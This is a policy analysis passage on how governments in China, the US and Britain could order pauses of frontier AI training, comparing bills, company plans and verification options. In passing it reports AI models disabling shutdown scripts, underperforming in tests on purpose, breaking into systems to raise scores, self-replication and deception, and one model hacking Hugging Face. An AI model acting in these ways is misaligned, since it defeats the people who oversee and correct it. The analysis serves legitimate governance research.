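**The amended Cybersecurity Law**, in force since January 2026, has a new clause on AI. The clause is mainly a policy signal and puts no new duties on developers, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. An older part of the law lets the government restrict network communications in an area during a major public security emergency. Such a restriction could cut people off from a model but wouldn't stop the chips from running.

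**Emergency powers** are the most plausible legal basis for stopping a training run. The national emergency plan of February 2025 includes AI incidents, and TC260 published a guide to grading and handling them in September 2025. Both describe how officials should respond, but the power to compel a company comes from the Emergency Response Law. After an accident, it lets governments close premises, restrict equipment and suspend business activities that could spread the harm. That wording would cover a data centre. A worrying test result is not yet an accident, but a Chinese court would be very unlikely to overrule officials who treated it as one.

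China appears to have no binding rule that sets a danger threshold for frontier models, even after the new rules of 2026. In April the CAC and four other agencies issued binding rules on AI companions (AI Safety in China, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, 2026). In July the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models to address problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (Chen, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, 2026). New export controls on AI followed in October.

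Officials don't seem to have used any of these powers publicly against a catastrophic risk. Their enforcement has mostly concerned content, fraud and unregistered services. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the CAC acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps that undressed people in photographs.

The written law may matter less than it would in the United States, because party leaders can tell companies what to do. In June 2025 Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot all switched off photo recognition in their chatbots during the national university entrance exam, to prevent cheating. It isn't clear whether officials ordered this, but rival companies did it at the same time. Losing one feature for a few days did them little harm, so the episode is weak evidence about a halt to training.

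### Thresholds and test results

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It has five risk levels, from low to "extremely serious", based on how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread (SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). None of these criteria is a test score that an institute could use as a threshold. The framework is not binding (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

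The next version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is more specific about loss of control. It describes reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately underperformed in tests, and broke into real systems to improve their scores. It also says that AI is showing signs of recursive self-improvement, meaning that models help improve themselves. But it still makes innovation the first priority, and calls only for research into shared norms on catastrophic risk.

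The Shanghai AI Laboratory has come closer to defining a trigger. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits, and says that crossing a red line requires suspending development, deployment or both. In July 2025 its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reported these results for recent Chinese and foreign models:

- No model crossed a red line for any risk.
- No model crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research.
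- Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or strategic deception.
- Most models crossed it for persuasion and manipulation.
- For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory couldn't rule out that most models had crossed it.

Those results are old for this field. In May 2026 Concordia AI, which publishes *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold, but no one publicly ordered a stop afterward.

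Official concern is uneven. In November 2025 CAICT, a think tank under MIIT, gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority, according to AI Safety in China. CAICT also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked safeguards against cyber misuse. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects more alarmed statements, including warnings of human extinction. MIRI, an American nonprofit, campaigns for an international halt, so it has a reason to emphasise such statements.

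Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the voluntary safety commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and others later joined a domestic pledge. But the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for only 31 of 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of the 857 models had results published at or before launch. The count includes many old, weak models, and companies may have run tests without publishing the results, as DeepSeek reportedly does.

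Disclosure by Chinese AI companies may be improving. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, describes MiniMax's tests of its new model, M4. The company said M4 had broken published encryption schemes with no publicly known break and could attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax withheld some capabilities from the public version and planned to offer them to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. DeepSeek also published a policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models.

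If MiniMax's account is right, M4 could well have justified a formal finding somewhere. But MiniMax seems to have assessed the danger and chosen the remedy itself, as an American company might have.

### How far outsiders could trust a Chinese finding

Beijing could impose a binding pause on every domestic developer. Companies there have little chance of beating the government in court, and no election will replace it. But this concentration of power also means no one independent of the leadership could contradict it if it hid a dangerous result or raised a false alarm for political reasons.

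The security services' priorities add to the doubt. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six categories of AI risk. According to SCSP, he began with political security, including fake videos of leaders, and proposed strengthening party leadership without slowing development. A regulator with these priorities might be quicker to stop a model that embarrasses the party than one that helps someone make a pathogen.

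Outside scrutiny is also weak. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that Beijing gives little consideration to nongovernmental groups in its approach to AI governance. An engineer who knew that a company was secretly training during a pause would have few safe places to report it.

If a Chinese body declared an open model safe, CAISI or UK AISI could download the published weights and check the claim, but they could not do the same for an unreleased model or a training run.

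### Chinese objections to American-led testing

Americans can test the leading open Chinese models, but Chinese institutes can't examine an unreleased Claude or GPT model. Chinese researchers argue that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system, according to Asia Society, but people in Washington can easily take this as a request for sensitive technology. TC260 also complains that the makers of closed models design the safeguards alone and that outsiders can hardly audit them. It concedes that people can strip the safeguards from open models, and that nobody can then repair every copy.

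**The testers are not neutral.** The NSA, which sets the American threshold for dangerous hacking ability, also spies on China. CAISI is part of the department that restricts chip exports to China, and politicians have used its reports on Chinese models to promote American ones. If these agencies ordered a Chinese developer to stop, the developer would have good reason to suspect their motives. TC260 lists export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off chips, software and services.

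**A pause would protect the leader.** After several American AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", as SCSP recounts. The suspicion behind these remarks is reasonable, since a company that is ahead gains if everyone has to stop where they are. The objection is weaker if developers have to stop only once their models reach a stated level of ability, because those behind could then catch up.

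China is not a member of the Network. Beijing prefers the United Nations and its own proposed Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. In November, President Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Chinese diplomats can therefore argue that Washington wants to test other countries' models without accepting common rules for its own.

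Asia Times (2026) reports claims in Chinese state media that the Trump administration sought talks because it feared losing the AI race. These claims are guesses about motives and have no bearing on whether American tests are accurate.

### The official talks

The US and Chinese governments held no official AI dialogue in 2025. The last round was in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated those talks largely as a way to stabilise relations, while the Americans concentrated on managing risk. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

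In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) said this promised to end a two-year freeze. Negotiators discussed AI again during trade talks in September, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive.

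Later that month, at the White House, the two presidents agreed to create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither side agreed to slow down. Trump had written beforehand that both he and China wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

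On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange good practice on testing models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). An incident channel could eventually carry a finding from one government to the other. But a week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

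Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", a vague phrase. New American restrictions on AI chips were already straining relations, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

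In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) favour an exchange of technical practice over an arms-control deal, and would leave export controls out of the talks. That approach is more likely to survive the next dispute between the two countries, but it wouldn't produce a pause.

### What a matched pause would need

The first step is **a shared threshold**. Hacking is a difficult place to start, because each government would reveal something about its own cyber weapons by explaining what worried it. Asia Society thinks nuclear and biological risks may be easier, since neither country wants other states or terrorists to gain abilities in these areas. As in the Network, the two governments could share a definition of the danger but keep some of their tests private.

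Washington and Beijing would also have to decide whether developers should stop on the same day or at the same level of ability. Beijing would resist a same-day stop because the Americans would keep their whole lead, while Washington would resist a shared threshold because the Chinese could catch up while the Americans waited. The Americans could offer more chips in return for a same-day stop, but that would reopen the question of export controls.

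A simultaneous announcement would stop either side from gaining a head start. Each government could make its orders conditional on the other's, with both taking effect at an agreed hour. Unless their technical staff had compared evidence beforehand, each government would have to trust the other's warning.

**Verification** would be easy for a pause in release and much harder for the others:

| What stops | What a foreign government could see | What it would still need |
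|---|---|---|
| Release | New products and published weights | Very little |
| Training | Heat and power use at large data centres | Inspectors, or trustworthy records of what the chips are doing |
| Internal use | Almost nothing | Company logs or informants |

Suppose a frontier training run takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in about 145 days and might draw 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A cluster of 10,000 chips would be much easier to hide, but in six months it would complete only about an eighth of the run. Cheating on a small scale would therefore gain fairly little, unless researchers found a much more efficient training method.

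A pause would also be hard to verify at the large clusters, because developers would still need chips to serve their customers. Satellites can show that a data centre is busy, but not whether it is training a model or running one for customers. Inspectors could find out, but each government would fear that the other's inspectors were there to steal model weights or map its infrastructure.

Beijing would also doubt American compliance. No US statute clearly lets the president halt domestic training, a judge could suspend an order within days, and the next president could cancel it. Chinese negotiators might reasonably ask for an act of Congress before agreeing to a pause.

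## Proposals to give the institutes force

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law that could halt frontier training, though members of both parties had written bills that would restrict developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had also published plans. Some of these proposals include a power to stop a model, but none of them names CAISI as the body that would use it. The one proposal that puts CAISI at the centre gives it no such power.

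### The bills in Congress

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 23 July, soon after OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face. It would let the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, order a developer to cut off a model's users or shut the model down. The order could come only after a "covered incident", in which a model does one of the following outside structured testing:

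- sabotages an instruction to shut it down
- behaves in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage
- hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring system
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

A CAISI finding could therefore never trigger an order by itself, because it would come from a test. It is also unclear whether the Hugging Face hack would count, since OpenAI said it happened during an internal evaluation, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The government could reply that the bill exempts only testing in a controlled environment, and that the exemption ended when the models got out.

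Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the bill would require developers to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release, so that it could test whether they help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Executive Order 14409 leaves this voluntary. Mills mentions no power to block a model that does badly in the tests, so the government might still have to rely on another law to block one.

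The most far-reaching of the House bills is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It comes from one part of their June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a developer's training, internal use or release of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped make a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

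An order would run as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. Before then, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which needs written findings and lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.
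4. Every order states what would end it. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those criteria, and must answer a request to lift it within 14 days.

These rules for restarting are the clearest in any of the American proposals, but the bill's protections for developers at the start of a pause are weaker. The Secretary both issues the order and decides the hearing, and no court can review a provisional order except on constitutional grounds. A developer could be idle for six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. Before making a finding, the Secretary must apply any test methods the department has published, but the bill doesn't require the department to publish any.

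Private auditors would supply much of the information. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor and give it access to their staff, records and systems, including systems for internal use. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary. Developers would also have 72 hours to report any loss of control over a model, even if no harm resulted. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that the government would learn a lot under this bill but could still act only on large events.

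Senate negotiators also wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models in September 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put the Energy Department in charge of mandatory tests before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

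### The companies' plans and the British ones

OpenAI's "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", published on 2 June 2026, would require CAISI to test every frontier model before release. CAISI would also develop ways to measure recursive self-improvement. It could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The plan relies on liability for severe harms to make companies careful, but it states this as a principle and leaves the legal standard to Congress. The best guide to the plan is a critical commentary by Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology.

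Anthropic replied eight days later with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a plan that would let the government block the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would be tied to worldwide revenue and rise with each violation. The plan covers four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. In an essay of the same name, Amodei compared the system to the FAA's control of aircraft. A government agency or government-licensed private bodies could do the testing. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Two days later, with no such protection in place, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company took them offline for everyone.

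Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes five principles for a law. Three cover risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. The other two would slow development directly, by making a developer with a much stronger model wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one, and by letting the government block risky training. Amodei still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of the waiting rule, according to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026).

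The main British proposals would give ministers the power to order a stop. The Commons committee's plan would base its use on UK AISI's findings, while Alex Sobel's amendment would limit it to emergency shutdowns of data centres and the AI in them.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who makes the finding | Who gives the order | What it could stop | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, through CISA | Homeland Security | A running model | The developer in the incident |
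| American AI Security Act | NSA | Nobody, on Mills's account | Release without NSA access | Each developer of a powerful model |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Training, internal use or release | The developer named |
| OpenAI's plan | CAISI | Nobody | Release, until the deadline | Each frontier developer |
| Anthropic's June plan | A public or licensed private tester | The government | Release | The developer of the failing model |
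| Amodei's November principles | Outside testers | The government; the wait is automatic | Risky training, and use of a new model to build the next | Every frontier developer, for the wait |
| Commons committee | UK AISI | Ministers | Release, with more control over training and internal use | Developers within British reach |
| Sobel's amendment | Ministers | Ministers | Data centres and the AI in them | Operators in Britain |

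The two House bills with stop powers also set out how a stop would work in practice:

| | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | None | 45 days, then 90 at a time |
| Appeal | To the department within 48 hours, which has five days to answer; then a federal appeals court | Hearing before the Secretary; a federal court once the order is final |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day; up to ten years in prison for wilful violations |
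| How it ends | Not stated | When the developer meets the order's criteria, or the order lapses |

A developer with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in about $110 million a day, so even the larger fine is less than a fifth of that. The threat of prison would probably deter its managers more.

Two of the bills use security agencies instead of CAISI. The Kill Switch Act uses CISA, which must consult the Director of National Intelligence, while the American AI Security Act uses the NSA. These agencies can handle classified evidence, and CISA already deals with attacks on essential services. But the NSA has an interest in hacking tools, and foreign developers would trust its verdict even less than CAISI's.

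The FRONTIER Act keeps the power in CAISI's parent department but gives the supervisory work to a new under secretary. According to LawAI, CAISI would have run the system of private auditors under the June draft. CAISI could still matter under the July bill if the Secretary published its tests as official methods, because the Secretary would then have to apply them before making a finding.

### One scenario under every proposal

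Suppose tests show that Company A's unreleased model doubles the speed of the company's AI research. A's staff use the model every day, and A has no plans to release it. Companies B and C are about four months behind.

Most of the proposals would not stop A. The Kill Switch Act would apply only after an incident outside testing. The American AI Security Act and OpenAI's plan provide for testing models before release, but A can delay release indefinitely. OpenAI's plan would at least have CAISI try to measure the speed-up, although Khan points out that nobody has agreed how to do so. Anthropic's June plan names automated research as a danger but provides only for blocking release. Sobel's amendment would apply only if the model ran in a British data centre and had caused an emergency. The Commons committee's plan might cover A's internal use of the model, but only in Britain.

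An order under the FRONTIER Act could stop A's internal use and training the day it was issued, but the finding needed to justify it would be hard to make. Faster research is not on the bill's list of dangers, so the Secretary would have to argue that it was about to lead to a danger that is, such as a model evading control. A's lawyers would reply that a speed-up is not an impending disaster, and the bill's wording would favor them.

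If the Secretary made the finding, the first two orders could last up to 135 days (45 + 90). B and C would reach A's current level after about 120 days, while A was still idle, and the Secretary would then need a separate finding against each. A could reasonably complain that the order had erased its lead and done very little for the public.

The bill would also make this process the only way for the government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer use an export letter for that reason, as it arguably did in June. The rule would not cover slower dangers, such as a speed-up in research, so officials could still try the older powers against those, though these powers provide no clear way to stop training.

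Amodei's November principles fit the scenario best. Once the rule applied to A's model, A would have to stop using it to build a successor for 60 to 90 days. A could keep using its older models, so it would lose the extra speed but not necessarily its lead. If the new model would have doubled A's pace, A would lose about 90 days of additional progress during a 90-day wait. B and C could keep working but would face the same wait once they built a model that strong. The government could also block A's next training run if it looked too risky.

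The wait therefore applies to the whole industry but affects only one company at a time. It is much less restrictive than a pause in training. It would also be hard to enforce, because an inspector would have to tell whether A's engineers had used the new model or an old one to write a piece of code. Evaluators inside the company with access to its logs could probably catch heavy use of the new model, but not an occasional question.

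Congress could make the FRONTIER Act much more useful for triggering an industry-wide pause with a small change. It could add AI-accelerated research to the Act's list of dangers and let the Secretary issue one order covering every model above a stated level of ability. Developers would then know in advance where they had to stop.

### The main objections

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, had described Amodei's November plan as **regulatory capture**, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. The suspicion is natural when a leading company asks for rules that a smaller rival could struggle to afford. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic.

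The thresholds partly address this charge. Anthropic's June plan covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The FRONTIER Act requires the private auditor only when a developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A start-up falls far below both thresholds, but a challenger would face the costs just as it became a serious competitor. Khan makes the same point about OpenAI's plan, whose tests could act as a "tollbooth".

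The waiting rule would be an odd request from a leader trying to entrench itself, because the company with the strongest model would have to wait first. OpenAI and Anthropic have also already accepted some delay. Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei's November essay disclosed a training delay at Anthropic. Looking responsible can be good for business, so this is only modest evidence of sincerity.

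Capture is a more serious worry when the companies help write the tests. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its methods with the firms whose models it tests. Khan thinks the government could acquire the expertise itself and, with only about five frontier developers to assess, could work faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

The risk of losing ground to China is a weak objection to stopping one dangerous model for a few weeks, but a stronger objection to a rule that applies repeatedly. If a developer built two much stronger models a year, waits of 60 to 90 days would take up about a third to a half of the year. Chinese developers would face no such limit on using their new models. The developer could use older models in the meantime, but this would slow it down more as AI gets better at research.

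Amodei takes the objection seriously, since one of his reasons for rejecting a general pause is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. To slow China down, he would keep export controls on chips, and he would also seek coordination with Beijing on safety. Congress could also let the government shorten a wait once the new model passed its tests. But if Chinese developers were only a month or two behind, a president would face great pressure to waive the rule altogether.

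Deadlines can let models through untested. Suppose CAISI can test three models at once, each test takes 30 days, and the law gives it 30 days to finish. If five developers submit models in the same week, two of the models will go on sale without a test. A developer with something to hide could time its submission for when CAISI was busy. Khan concludes that the duty would bind only as far as CAISI had the capacity to test.

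The law could instead forbid release until the test is finished. That would turn every staff shortage at CAISI into an unplanned pause, and a government could test slowly to hold back a company it disliked. A better answer is for CAISI to charge a fee for each submission and hire ahead of demand. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund FDA reviewers, and reviews have become much faster. If a test still ran late and the model's early results looked bad, the director could extend the deadline once, in writing.

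The main objection to letting CAISI or UK AISI order a stop themselves is loss of trust, because developers would be less candid with a body that could close them down. A legal right of access would replace only some of the information they now volunteer.

### Separating the tester from the enforcer

Congress or Parliament could keep the institute as an adviser and give a separate regulator the power to order a pause. This would protect candour and improve the evidence. A body that has shut down a company for three months has a reason to find that the danger was real, so it should not run the test that ends the pause. The regulator would also have to be convinced that the institute's finding was sound, which might catch a false alarm.

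The main drawback of separating the institute from the regulator is that the regulator can ignore the institute. American transport safety has worked this way since the 1970s, when Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board independent of the Transportation Department. The board investigates accidents but can't order anyone to act on its recommendations. In 1990 it put automatic braking systems for trains on its list of most wanted improvements. The board kept its reputation for honesty, but Congress didn't make the systems compulsory for many lines until 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people.

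A second regulator would need enough technical staff to understand the test results, and governments pay less than the companies they would be hiring from. The regulator could be small if it left the testing to the institute. A Senate bill in the 2023–24 U.S. Congress proposed something similar, an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models.

Separation can also go too far, and the confidentiality clause in Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law is an example. If Congress passed that bill together with the FRONTIER Act, CAISI might learn that a model was dangerous, but the Commerce Secretary might be unable to act on that finding. The Secretary would then have to wait for a private auditor hired by the developer to find the same thing. Congress could fix this by protecting only what staff volunteer and letting the regulator use test results and any records the law requires developers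 to hand over.

The most workable division of powers would give the institute a legal right to test models during training and internal use, and a duty to send any finding to the regulator and publish a summary. The regulator would have a few days to issue an order or refuse in writing, so it could not quietly ignore the finding. The model would stay on hold in the meantime. The institute would run the tests that determine when an order ends, but would not need the power to punish anyone.

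Britain is closer to this arrangement than the United States, because UK AISI has the staff and the Commons committee has proposed the same division of roles. But most of the developers are American, so a British regulator would have little development to stop. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act already covers most of the regulator's role, but it still needs a government tester whose findings the Secretary must respond to.
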